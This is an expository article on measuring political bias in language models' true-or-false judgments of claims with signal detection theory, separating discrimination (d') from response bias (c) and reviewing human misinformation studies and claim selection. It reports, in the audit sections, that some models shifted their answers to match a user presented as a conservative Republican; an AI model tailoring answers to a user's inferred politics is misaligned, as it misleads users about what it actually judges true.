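# Discrimination and response bias in language models' judgments of political claims

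## Two ways a model can be less accurate about one side

Suppose a tester asks a language model to judge several hundred factual political claims as "true" or "false", on matters such as whether a crime rate rose, how a senator voted or what a law costs. The model makes more errors on claims that favour the right than on claims that favour the left. This difference could come from either of two faults, so it is not enough to show that the model is biased.

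The model may be worse at telling true claims from false ones when they favour the right, perhaps because its training text covered those subjects thinly. This is poor discrimination. Or it may tell them apart equally well on both sides but require stronger evidence before it accepts a claim that favours the right. This is response bias, a tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the facts. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures each separately.

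Here, a left-favourable claim is a factual claim that would help the left if people believed it, and a right-favourable claim is one that would help the right. Either kind can be true or false. "Unemployment fell under the last Democratic president" is left-favourable whether or not unemployment fell, and "Violent crime rose after the city cut its police budget" is right-favourable whether or not violent crime rose. The method needs both true and false claims from each side.

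### Lean in opinions and lean in judging facts

Most audits of political bias in language models measure which opinions a model voices or which arguments it favours, rather than how accurate it is about each side. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a large audit by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republican and Democratic raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

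One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because execution gives people no second chance. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, but it couldn't be marked wrong against an answer key. Hall commented that people might agree on the basic facts here and still disagree about which values matter most.

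Other audits use questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all leaned left on three instruments, and that their answers shifted a good deal when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular chatbots a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 general election. The chatbots tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news article about the study.

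In a test of factual judgment, the model gives an answer that a tester can score against an established verdict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, the model receives a claim and the name of the person who made it, and must choose a label on a scale from "True" down to "Pants on fire", or "Not enough information".

A lean in a model's opinions doesn't imply a lean in its factual judgments, or vice versa. A model could favour abolishing the death penalty and still judge claims about murder rates without error. Another could decline every request for an opinion and yet reject true right-favourable claims more often than true left-favourable ones. Hall and his coauthors left questions with clear factual answers to future work, so their result gives a reason to study factual judgment but does not measure it.

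### Four outcomes and a threshold

Radar researchers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, and cognitive scientists soon adapted it to human decisions (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*). A central idea of the theory came from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that how heavy a weight feels varies randomly from one lift to the next.

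Applied to claims, the theory starts from counts of four outcomes. The model can accept a true claim (a hit), reject a true claim (a miss), accept a false claim (a false alarm), or reject a false claim (a correct rejection). The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Together with the numbers of true and false claims, these two rates determine all four counts, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA.

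Neither rate means much alone. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw it" to every one. The person may have excellent memory, or may have total amnesia and a habit of saying yes. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish the two. Similarly, a model that accepts every true claim in a test with no false claims may be good at telling true claims from false ones, or may simply accept every claim.

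In the theory, each claim looks true to the judge to some degree, represented by a position on a line from "looks false" on the left to "looks true" on the right. True claims look truer on average, but some sound odd and some false claims sound plausible, so the positions form two overlapping bell curves, one for false claims and one for true claims. The judge accepts any claim that falls to the right of a threshold on the line.

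*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that can easily be adapted to true and false claims. The false-claim curve is centred at 0 and the true-claim curve at 2, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's spread) of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, 93.32% of the true claims lie to its right (hits), as do 30.85% of the false ones (false alarms). Moving the threshold right lowers both percentages and moving it left raises both, so hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves overlap less.

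### Computing d' and c

A tester sees only the two rates and has to infer the curves from them. This is done with the z-transform, a standard spreadsheet function that converts a proportion into a distance. For a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 0.99 and z(.16) is about −0.99. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so going from .50 to .60 covers a quarter of a standard deviation, while .89 to .99 covers more than one.

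Call the centre of the true-claim curve T, the centre of the false-claim curve F, and the threshold t. With both standard deviations at 1, the share of true claims above the threshold gives z(H) = T − t, and the share of false claims above it gives z(FA) = F − t. Subtract the second from the first and the threshold drops out:

d' = z(H) − z(FA) = T − F

This is discrimination, or sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". It is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the judge cannot tell true claims from false ones at all. Averaging the two z-scores and reversing the sign gives the other quantity:

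c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)] = t − ½ (T + F)

The criterion, c, measures how far the acceptance threshold lies from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a sceptical judge, who rejects true claims more often than they accept false ones, and negative for a credulous judge. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, z(H) is 1.5 and z(FA) is −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5, as in the drawing.

The sign of c needs checking in other work because conventions differ. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, so that negative values indicate scepticism. The encyclopedia entry prints the formula without the minus sign, although its text assigns −1 to a person who says "yes" too freely.

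In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied these formulas to people's judgments of whether news is real or fake. In their analysis, d' describes how well a reader tells real news from fake, and c describes how real a story must look before the reader calls it real. The arithmetic is the same when a language model judges political claims.

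### One accuracy, two explanations

Suppose two models each judge 100 true and 100 false claims favourable to each side. On the left-favourable claims, each model accepts 84 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones, so it judges 168 of 200 correctly (84%). On the right-favourable claims, each judges 138 of 200 correctly (69%). A report of accuracy alone would show the same results for both models.

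| Claims and model | H | FA | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable, both models | .84 | .16 | .84 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Right-favourable, ill-informed model | .69 | .31 | .69 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Right-favourable, sceptical model | .39 | .01 | .69 | 2.05 | 1.30 |

The ill-informed model accepts 69 of the true right-favourable claims and 31 of the false ones. As on the other side, its errors fall equally in both directions and its threshold is at the midpoint, but the curves are half as far apart. This model lacks knowledge about the right-favourable claims. Moving its threshold would not help, because the midpoint is already the best place for it when there are equal numbers of true and false claims.

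The sceptical model accepts only 39 of the true right-favourable claims and one of the false ones. Its curves for true and false claims are slightly farther apart than they are for left-favourable claims, so it distinguishes true from false at least as well. It rejects most of the true claims because its threshold for accepting them is too high. If the threshold moved back to the midpoint, the model would get about 85% of these claims right without any improvement in its ability to tell true from false.

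The sensitivity gap is the difference in d' between the two sides, and the threshold gap is the difference in c. The ill-informed model has a sensitivity gap of 1.00 and no threshold gap. The sceptical model has almost no sensitivity gap and a threshold gap of 1.30. A real model could have both gaps.

Accuracy also does not show which way a threshold has moved. A model that accepted 99 of the true right-favourable claims and 61 of the false ones would also score 69%, with d' again at 2.05 but c at −1.30. It would be far too ready to accept right-favourable claims, but a critic who saw only its accuracy might accuse it of being too reluctant to accept them.

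Accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test. If three quarters of the right-favourable claims were false, the sceptical model would score 84% on them, and the accuracy figures would no longer show its deficit even though its behaviour had not changed. The ill-informed model would still score 69%.

Separating discrimination from response bias matters because the two call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from industry. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults.

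### What the two numbers leave open

Real models can differ in the same way as the imaginary ones, though this example is not from politics. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether to act, for instance whether to call an outside tool before answering. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracies (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), .65 and .64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

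They also changed the criterion on purpose, by shifting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction and then training the model to imitate its shifted version. In four models, this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. So the two quantities are separable inside a language model, not just two descriptions of the same answers. Experiments with tools don't show whether one can differ between left-favourable and right-favourable claims without the other.

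Reading a low d' as "lacks knowledge" is also a little too strong, because d' describes only a model's answers, and a model may contain information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on true and false statements, with and without negation, in six base models (models before the further training that turns them into assistants) and their post-trained versions. Probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states) separated true statements from false ones with perfect or near-perfect scores in every model. Several of the base models still answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. A tester who had only those base models' answers would have computed a low d' and might well have wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

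A high c is also ambiguous. Because c is the threshold minus the midpoint, it rises by the same amount whether the threshold moves up or both curves move down an equal distance. If a model judged every right-favourable claim, true or false, slightly less likely to be true than its left-favourable counterpart, it could apply one fixed standard to everything and still show a threshold gap. True-or-false answers cannot separate these cases, so "demands more before accepting" has to cover both. Dong and colleagues add that a criterion computed from plain yes-or-no labels is relative to the examples in the benchmark, so zero on one benchmark need not mean the same as zero on another.

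According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is free of response bias only if both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and have equal standard deviations, and yes-or-no answers are not enough to test either assumption. If the assumptions are wrong, the sceptical model's d' would be distorted most, because it depends on the far tail of the false-claim curve. That model accepted one false claim in 100. If it had accepted three, its d' would have been 1.60 instead of 2.05.

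### Sides of claims, because a model has no side

Research on people usually compares judgments of congenial and uncongenial material. Batailler and colleagues expect partisan bias to appear in c, meaning that a person should need less apparent truth to call a story real when it agrees with their ideology than when it conflicts with it. If a study includes participants from both parties, the same story can serve in both conditions, since a story favorable to Democrats is congenial to Democrats and uncongenial to Republicans. The story's peculiarities, such as an obscure subject or a wild-sounding headline, then tend to balance out.

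A language model does not belong to a party or vote, so no claim is congenial to it in that sense. The comparison therefore has to be between left-favourable and right-favourable claims. These are different sets of claims, so if the false claims on one side happen to be cruder, the model will look more discerning about that side for reasons unrelated to politics. A threshold gap is also not, by itself, evidence of motivated reasoning, which means processing information so as to reach a wanted conclusion. Showing motivated reasoning would require a separate argument that the model wants a particular conclusion.

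People can, however, give a model a political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a "left" and a "right" fact-checking chatbot that had access to different web sources. The left bot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right bot 80% to 86%, and the accuracy of each depended partly on its sources. A user can have a similar effect without intending it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the answers shifted considerably when the user appeared to be a Republican. In cases like these, a tester could reasonably call some claims congenial to the assigned sources or to the user described in the prompt. If a model has neither, the tester can classify claims only by their political side.

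## What studies of people found

Psychologists have used signal detection theory to study partisan judgment in people for several years, mostly with news headlines. Participants are typically American Democrats or Republicans, who read a mix of true and false headlines, half favouring each party, and mark each one true or false. Researchers then compute d' and c separately for congenial and uncongenial headlines. In most of these data sets, c differs considerably between the two, while d' differs little or not at all.

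### Lazy, biased or both

Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two studies by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had asked about 800 people in one and about 2,600 in the other how accurate real and fake headlines were. Participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents. People who did well on the puzzles were better at telling real news from fake, whichever party the news favoured. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news more because of lazy thinking than because of partisan bias.

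Batailler and colleagues replied that the two explanations are compatible. Lazy thinking should lower d' and partisanship should shift c, so one person could show both. To test this, they reduced the accuracy ratings to "real" or "fake" and computed d' and c twice for each person, once for each kind of headline. The table gives the size of each effect as generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the effect accounts for.

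| Effect | On d' | On c |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence (congenial or uncongenial), first study | .044 | .088 |
| Congruence, second study | .004 | .028 |
| Congruence, both studies pooled | .010 | .040 |
| Puzzle score, both studies pooled | .026 | .004 |

Puzzle scores mattered more for d', and congruence more for c. The difference in c between congenial and uncongenial headlines was about the same at every puzzle score, so people who reasoned well were no less partisan in their thresholds. Batailler and colleagues note that only the effect of congruence on c came close to medium size by the usual conventions.

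The table also shows that people were slightly better at telling real news from fake when it was congenial. The direction of this small sensitivity difference explains much of the dispute. Pennycook and Rand expected partisan bias to make people worse at telling real congenial news from fake, and they dismissed it as an explanation because the data showed the opposite. But if partisan bias instead means a lower threshold for judging congenial news real, the same data show a lot of it. An audit that reports "no partisan bias" in a language model could be ambiguous in the same way, because it might have tested only for a sensitivity gap.

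The reanalysis had two weaknesses. The studies used few headlines, so a handful of odd ones could have swayed the results. In most research of this kind, fake headlines also appear with a dubious outlet's name and real ones with a mainstream outlet's name, so a reader can get a high d' by recognising the outlet, without knowing anything about the claim.

### Four experiments without news outlets

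Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, used more headlines and showed them without their outlets. They ran four preregistered experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The final samples totalled 2,423 people in the United States, split about evenly between self-identified Democrats and Republicans. Each person read 60 headlines, with 15 true and 15 false ones favouring each party.

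To choose the first set, the researchers had 120 liberals and 120 conservatives rate the slant of 120 candidate headlines and report whether they had heard each claim before. They kept only the headlines that both groups saw as clearly partisan, then matched the two parties' headlines on familiarity. A headline counted as congenial if it favoured the reader's own party.

The fourth experiment gives the most detailed figures. In one condition, 289 people judged whether each headline was true before deciding whether they would share it. The table shows their average d' and c. The last three columns are calculated for a hypothetical reader with exactly these average scores.

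| Headlines | d' | c | H | FA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 0.58 | −0.23 | .70 | .48 | .61 |
| Uncongenial | 0.55 | 0.57 | .38 | .20 | .59 |

The difference in d' is less than 0.04 and the difference in c is 0.80. The imaginary reader is more likely to accept a false congenial headline (48%) than a true uncongenial one (38%). Yet accuracy differs by only two percentage points, because when d' is this low, a shift in the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other by about as much. The sceptical model in the previous section lost 15 points of accuracy to its threshold because its d' was much higher. A test that compared only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the partisanship in this experiment.

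In the first experiment, congruence again had a large effect on c and no detectable effect on d'. In the second, the researchers tried to change how carefully people thought. Some participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction, while others had unlimited time and instructions to think about the answer. Careful thought slightly raised d' for truth judgments but did not change the partisan difference in thresholds.

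In the third experiment, participants wrote about why a personal value mattered to them or about a time they had failed to live up to it. The writing changed how they felt about themselves and how confident they were, but it did not change the partisan difference either. The researchers had hoped the experiment would help show whether partisan thresholds are motivated or a rational use of prior beliefs, but that question remained open.

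People who were good at telling true from false were not noticeably less partisan. Across the four experiments, the correlation between a person's overall d' and their partisan difference in c ranged from −.02 to .17 for truth judgments. If the same holds for language models, which would need to be tested, a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily have a smaller threshold gap.

Gawronski and colleagues also tested whether d' or c better predicts a person's belief in falsehoods. Both are calculated from the false-alarm rate, so correlating them with belief in the same false headlines would have been partly circular. The researchers therefore computed the predictors from half of the headlines and counted the believed falsehoods in the other half. In the combined data, the partisan difference in c predicted belief in congenial falsehoods with standardised coefficients of .38 and .44,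 depending on which half served as the predictor. The coefficients for d' were −.07 and −.02. More partisan readers also believed fewer uncongenial falsehoods, since they rejected more uncongenial headlines, whether true or false. These regressions did not include a person's general readiness to believe headlines, which later work added.

The results also depended on the question participants were asked. Those who decided only whether to share a headline had a d' close to zero, although others who were asked about truth could tell true from false to some extent. In the fourth experiment, d' for sharing was 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.01 for uncongenial ones when no truth question came first. Judging truth first raised the threshold for sharing and reduced the partisan difference in that threshold from 0.88 to 0.48. Asking a model whether it would repeat or recommend a claim might therefore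 produce quite different values from asking whether the claim is true.

### Thirty-one studies pooled

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 headline experiments in the United States and fitted a single signal detection model to all 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. On average, participants judged 68% of headlines correctly, with a discrimination of 1.19 and no overall tendency towards answering "true" or "false".

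Their bias measure has the opposite sign to c, so a positive number means more readiness to answer "true". Congruence raised it by 0.29, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.22 to 0.37. The estimated effect on discrimination was 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20. That interval only just includes zero, so the result doesn't rule out the small advantage for congenial news that Batailler and colleagues found, though it makes a large one unlikely.

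The 0.80 from the fourth experiment is a difference between two categories of headline, while the 0.29 from the pooled data is a regression coefficient whose size depends on the units of its scale, which runs from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show whether partisanship was weaker in the pooled data.

Values of d', whether for people or models, also need careful interpretation because they describe performance on a particular set of claims in a particular format. Discrimination was about twice as high in the pooled data as in the fourth experiment, probably in part because many of the pooled studies named the outlet. Sultan and colleagues found that discrimination was higher by 0.44 when the source appeared with the headline. Gawronski and colleagues also left out true headlines that seemed too widely known, which would have made their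 task harder.

The general tendency to answer "true" or "false" also varied widely across studies. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the choice of headlines may partly explain this. False headlines usually come from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream news, so the two can differ in ways unrelated to truth.

In the six pooled studies that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before (an effect of 1.03 on bias). Familiarity had no credible effect on discrimination. People may have seen more of the news that suits their side, so familiarity could explain some or all of the congruence effect. Matching the two parties' headlines on familiarity, as Gawronski and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

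### A deadline moves d' and congruence moves c

If discrimination and response bias are separate, it should be possible to change each without changing the other. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) came close to showing this in both directions with a single experiment on 760 Americans. Each participant judged 32 headlines that looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and a source. Half had no time limit, and the other half had to answer within six seconds or lose the bonus payment for that headline.

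| Change | Effect on discrimination | Effect on bias towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Six-second deadline | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| More congenial headline, no deadline | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | 0.21 (0.16 to 0.26) |

The deadline lowered discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17 and accuracy from 73% to 70%, without a credible change in bias. Congruence changed bias by about the same amount with and without the deadline, but did not credibly change discrimination. A single factor, such as general carelessness, could not easily explain both rows of the table. Dong and colleagues' experiments with language models, described in the previous section, showed only the second pattern, a change in bias with roughly constant discrimination.

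The estimated effect of congruence on discrimination (d') is slightly negative in this experiment, slightly positive in the meta-analysis and the reanalysis, and near zero in the fourth experiment of Gawronski and colleagues. These results are not fully independent, because the meta-analysis pooled existing experiments and may include some of the same data. Even so, the effect on d' changes sign across these results, while the effect on response bias (c) is always in the same direction.

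### Politicians' statements in Argentina

All the evidence described so far comes from American headlines. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) tested whether the pattern holds for politicians' own words in another country. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data.

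In the study, 1,353 Argentines judged 30 statements by politicians. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, had rated half of them true and half false. Every participant intended to vote for one of the country's two main coalitions, 722 for the centre-left and 631 for the centre-right. A separate sample of about 1,200 people rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters. These ratings placed each statement on a left-right scale, and a statement counted as more congenial the further it lay towards the participant's own side.

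An increase of one standard deviation in how congenial a statement was raised overall belief (c with the sign reversed) by 0.66 and discernment (d') by 0.08. The effect on belief was a registered hypothesis. The effect on discernment deserves less weight because it came from an exploratory analysis, though its interval (0.05 to 0.11) excludes zero.

Perez Santangelo and Solovey point out that discernment can improve while accuracy falls if the threshold also moves. Their estimates can illustrate this. For statements that favour neither side, a reader with a d' of 1.00 and a neutral threshold would judge 69% correctly. For statements one standard deviation more congenial, d' would rise to 1.08 and c would fall to −0.66. Accuracy would drop to 67%, because the reader would accept 55% of the false statements instead of 31%.

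The effect on belief was far larger than in the time-pressure experiment, where the coefficient of 0.21 corresponds to a change of two standard deviations. The scales differ, so the ratio means little, but the effect was probably larger partly because each statement appeared with the politician's name, office and photograph. The researchers had left out media outlets so that nobody could judge a statement by its source, but supporters could still judge it by its speaker. The same problem can arise in tests of language models. The fact-checking test in the previous section gives the model the speaker's name, so a threshold gap in such a test might reflect how the model treats the speakers as well as the claims.

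### Party differences and congruence effects together

In the meta-analysis, Republicans' discrimination was 0.42 lower than Democrats', with an interval from 0.32 to 0.51. This difference is larger than any effect of congruence on discrimination in these studies. It comes from comparing Democrats with Republicans across all headlines. It is compatible with the finding that politics mainly affects the threshold, c, because that finding comes from comparing congenial with uncongenial headlines across all readers.

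The invented example below shows how both can be true. Its average d' and party difference match the meta-analysis, and its thresholds were chosen for simplicity.

| Reader | Claims | d' | c | H | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Left-favourable | 1.40 | −0.15 | .80 | .29 |
| Democrat | Right-favourable | 1.40 | 0.15 | .71 | .20 |
| Republican | Left-favourable | 0.98 | 0.15 | .63 | .26 |
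| Republican | Right-favourable | 0.98 | −0.15 | .74 | .37 |

The Democrat has the higher d' for both sides' claims, with a party difference of 0.42. Average d' is 1.19 for both congenial claims (the first and last rows) and uncongenial ones, but average c is −0.15 for congenial claims and 0.15 for uncongenial ones. The two readers are equally partisan, but the Democrat is better informed about these particular claims.

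Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that false news tends to favour conservative positions and true news tends to favour liberal ones, and that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites. Such differences in what people read could lower Republicans' discrimination even if members of both parties reason equally well. The size of the party difference in discrimination could also depend on which headlines researchers choose. The meta-analysis found no credible difference between the parties in how congruence affected their thresholds, while Batailler and colleagues found a slightly stronger partisan bias among Republicans.

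A third way to read the table, and the one that matters most for language models, is to average the two readers. Their average d' is 1.19 and their average c is 0, both for left-favourable claims and for right-favourable claims. A balanced panel of partisans can therefore show no gap in d' or c between the two sides even though every member is biased, because their biases cancel.

A language model is more like a single reader than like the panel. A model that answered like the Democrat in the table would have a threshold gap of 0.30 and no sensitivity gap. Another model could have the same threshold gap but a lower d' on both sides, which would make it less well informed but equally lopsided.

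### General scepticism and myside bias

A reader who rejects most headlines that conflict with their political views may be partisan, or may reject most headlines of any kind. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates three quantities: truth sensitivity, measured as d'; the acceptance threshold, which is a person's general readiness to call information true; and myside bias, which is the difference between a person's thresholds for information that conflicts with their political views and information that agrees with them.

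When there are equal numbers of claims on each side, a simple way to measure overall scepticism and myside bias is to take the average and the difference of the two sides' thresholds, c. In the fourth experiment of Gawronski and colleagues, the average is 0.17 and the difference is 0.80. Someone with thresholds of −0.4 and 0.4 has the same myside bias as someone with thresholds of 0.6 and 1.4, but the second person is far more sceptical and will believe fewer falsehoods from either side.

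Hubeny and colleagues ran two preregistered studies. In one, Democrats and Republicans judged political statements. In the other, people with favourable or unfavourable attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines judged statements for or against the vaccines. This second study shows that the method doesn't require grouping people by party. The researchers also measured 15 traits, including the main dimensions of personality, self-esteem and intellectual humility.

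In both studies, sensitivity was higher among people who scored well on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views), and lower among people inclined to believe in conspiracies. The acceptance threshold and myside bias each explained a considerable part of the variation in who believed falsehoods. Neither had a robust relation to any of the traits measured, so both seem hard to predict from other characteristics, at least in people.

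The same separation applies to language models, so a tester should report both the average of c across the sides and the threshold gap. Training a model to be more cautious might raise c equally for left-favourable and right-favourable claims. The model would then reject more true claims, but its threshold gap would not change.

### What carries over to a language model

These studies' methods for selecting and labelling claims can be used almost unchanged to test language models. A tester can use the same four groups (true and false claims favourable to each side), take verdicts on truth from fact-checkers, leave out the names of outlets and speakers, and keep only claims that people from both parties agree favour the same side. Gawronski and colleagues also excluded headlines that attribute a statement to someone. If a headline reports that a senator said crime had doubled, an answer of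 "true" from a person or a model could mean that crime doubled or only that the senator said so.

The balance between readers of opposite parties, described in the previous section, does not apply to models. The difference of 0.80 in the fourth experiment of Gawronski and colleagues comes from comparing responses to essentially the same headlines, whereas a model's threshold gap compares two different sets of claims.

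A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could provide a rough check on whether the two sets of claims are comparable. If both groups judged the same claims, their partisan biases should largely cancel, as in the invented example. Any remaining gap between the sides would suggest that the two sets differ in plausibility or difficulty. This evidence would not be conclusive, because one party might be more biased than the other, and a claim that sounds odd to people need not be unusual in a model's training text.

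Testers of models also have to gain precision by adding claims. Researchers who study people can use just 15 headlines per group because they average over hundreds of readers. A model counts as one reader, and asking it about the same claim a hundred times shows only how stable its answer is. With 15 claims in a group, accepting nine instead of eight changes c by about 0.08, which is more than a quarter of the threshold gap in the invented example.

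Familiarity is harder to account for with a model because people can report whether they have seen a headline before, but a model can't dependably report what was in its training data. If repetition makes a model readier to accept a claim, as it does with people, then unequal coverage of the two sides in the training data could produce a threshold gap. The studies of people give no reason to expect that gap to favour a particular side, since people's thresholds vary with their party and a model has no party.

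## Choosing the claims

A tester needs both true and false claims for each political side, which makes four groups. If the claims in one group also differ from the rest in age, obscurity or wording, the tester can mistake the effect of that difference for a gap in the model's sensitivity or threshold between the two sides.

### Why a test needs true claims

Fact-checkers' archives contain few true claims, though they are the obvious place to look for claims. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, gathered 60,000 English-language fact-checks and sorted the verdicts into true and false. Ninety percent were false, and for 2024 they could find only 30 true claims. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, a benchmark built from the work of 104 fact-checking organisations, report that about 0.3% of fact-checks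 yield a fully acceptable claim, meaning one that is accurate, with no crucial context missing and no misused images.

Testing a model on false claims alone gives ambiguous results. For example, at least two quite different models would accept 20% of the false left-favourable claims and 10% of the false right-favourable ones.

| Model | Claims | FA | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sceptical of right-favourable claims | Left-favourable | .20 | .88 | 2.02 | −0.17 |
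| | Right-favourable | .10 | .76 | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| Better informed about right-favourable claims | Left-favourable | .20 | .80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| | Right-favourable | .10 | .90 | 2.56 | 0 |

One model has a threshold gap and almost no sensitivity gap, while the other has only a sensitivity gap. Their false-alarm rates are identical, so only their judgments of true claims distinguish them.

### Claims that circulate widely

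Garrett and Bond, communication researchers at Ohio State University, took the claims for their 2021 article in *Science Advances* from viral news stories. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they picked 20 stories from the 5,000 with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter, ten with a clearly true key claim and ten with a clearly false one. They summarised each claim in a short statement. A representative panel that began with 1,204 Americans judged the statements in 12 survey waves, on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false".

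To determine which party each of the 240 statements favoured, five Democrats and five Republicans, recruited separately, said whether the statement, if true, would make them feel better or worse about each party. If the two groups contradicted each other, the statement counted as favouring neither side.

Of the true statements, 65.0% favoured the left and 10.0% the right. Of the false ones, 23.3% favoured the left and 45.8% the right. In numbers of statements, that comes to:

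| | Favours left | Favours right | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78 | 12 | 30 |
| False | 28 | 55 | 37 |

Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true statements from false ones, and more inclined to call statements true in general. But people on both sides tended to believe claims that suited their politics, and with this mix of claims, this made liberals more accurate and conservatives less so. Ohio State University's press release about the study, *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), gives two examples. In one, 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans called a true statement about overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities "definitely true". In the other, 2% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said the same of the false claim that Hillary Clinton had colluded with Russia over uranium.

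Garrett and Bond measured discrimination with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. They estimated that an average participant would score 0.63 if 10% of the true statements favoured their own party, and 0.77 if 90% did. The same increase among false statements would lower the score from 0.71 to 0.60.

A hypothetical liberal and conservative show how much the mix of claims can affect d'. They are equally well informed, with a d' of 1.20 for every kind of claim, and equally partisan, with a c of −0.3 for congenial claims, 0.3 for uncongenial ones and 0 for the rest. If both judge all 240 statements and we compute one d' for each reader without separating the sides, the liberal gets 1.40 and the conservative 0.94.

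The mix of claims does not explain everything Garrett and Bond found. Conservatism still predicted lower sensitivity after they controlled for the proportions of congenial and uncongenial claims. The conservative in the invented example is also slightly more sceptical overall than the liberal, whereas the conservatives in the study were more credulous than the liberals.

The same mix would distort a language model's test results if the test reported only accuracy. Of the right-favourable statements, 55 are false and only 12 are true. On these statements, the sceptical model from the first section would score 88%, while a model with H at .84 and FA at .16 would score 84%.

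Computing H and FA separately within each side removes this distortion, because each rate then comes from a single cell. But there are only 12 true right-favourable claims, so accepting ten of them instead of nine would raise a model's d' for that side by 0.29.

### A random sample of the news

Most researchers choose their claims by hand, and a different reasonable choice might have given a different result. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, tested this on the larger of the two Pennycook and Rand studies described in the previous section. That study used 24 headlines, six in each cell, and found that Clinton supporters told real news from fake better than Trump supporters did. He repeated the analysis 500 times with the same participants, each time using 16 of the headlines drawn at random, four from each cell. Clinton supporters were significantly better in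 only 49.2% of the draws.

For his own study, he defined the news he wanted to describe as all checkable information about politics, true or false. He approximated this with 775,282 items from Google News and 710 fact-checked items from Snopes, PolitiFact and Truth or Fiction, all from October 2019 to May 2020. He drew items at random from each of the two collections, discarding opinion pieces and non-political stories, until he had 40 from each. Of these 80 items, 49 were true and 31 were false.

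A sample of 1,393 Americans then each rated the accuracy of eight items from 0 to 6. In his regression, people who called themselves extremely liberal rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for those who called themselves extremely conservative, so conservatives were less discerning. They were also less affected by congruence. Liberals gave noticeably more credit to congenial items, while the most conservative participants showed no detectable preference for them.

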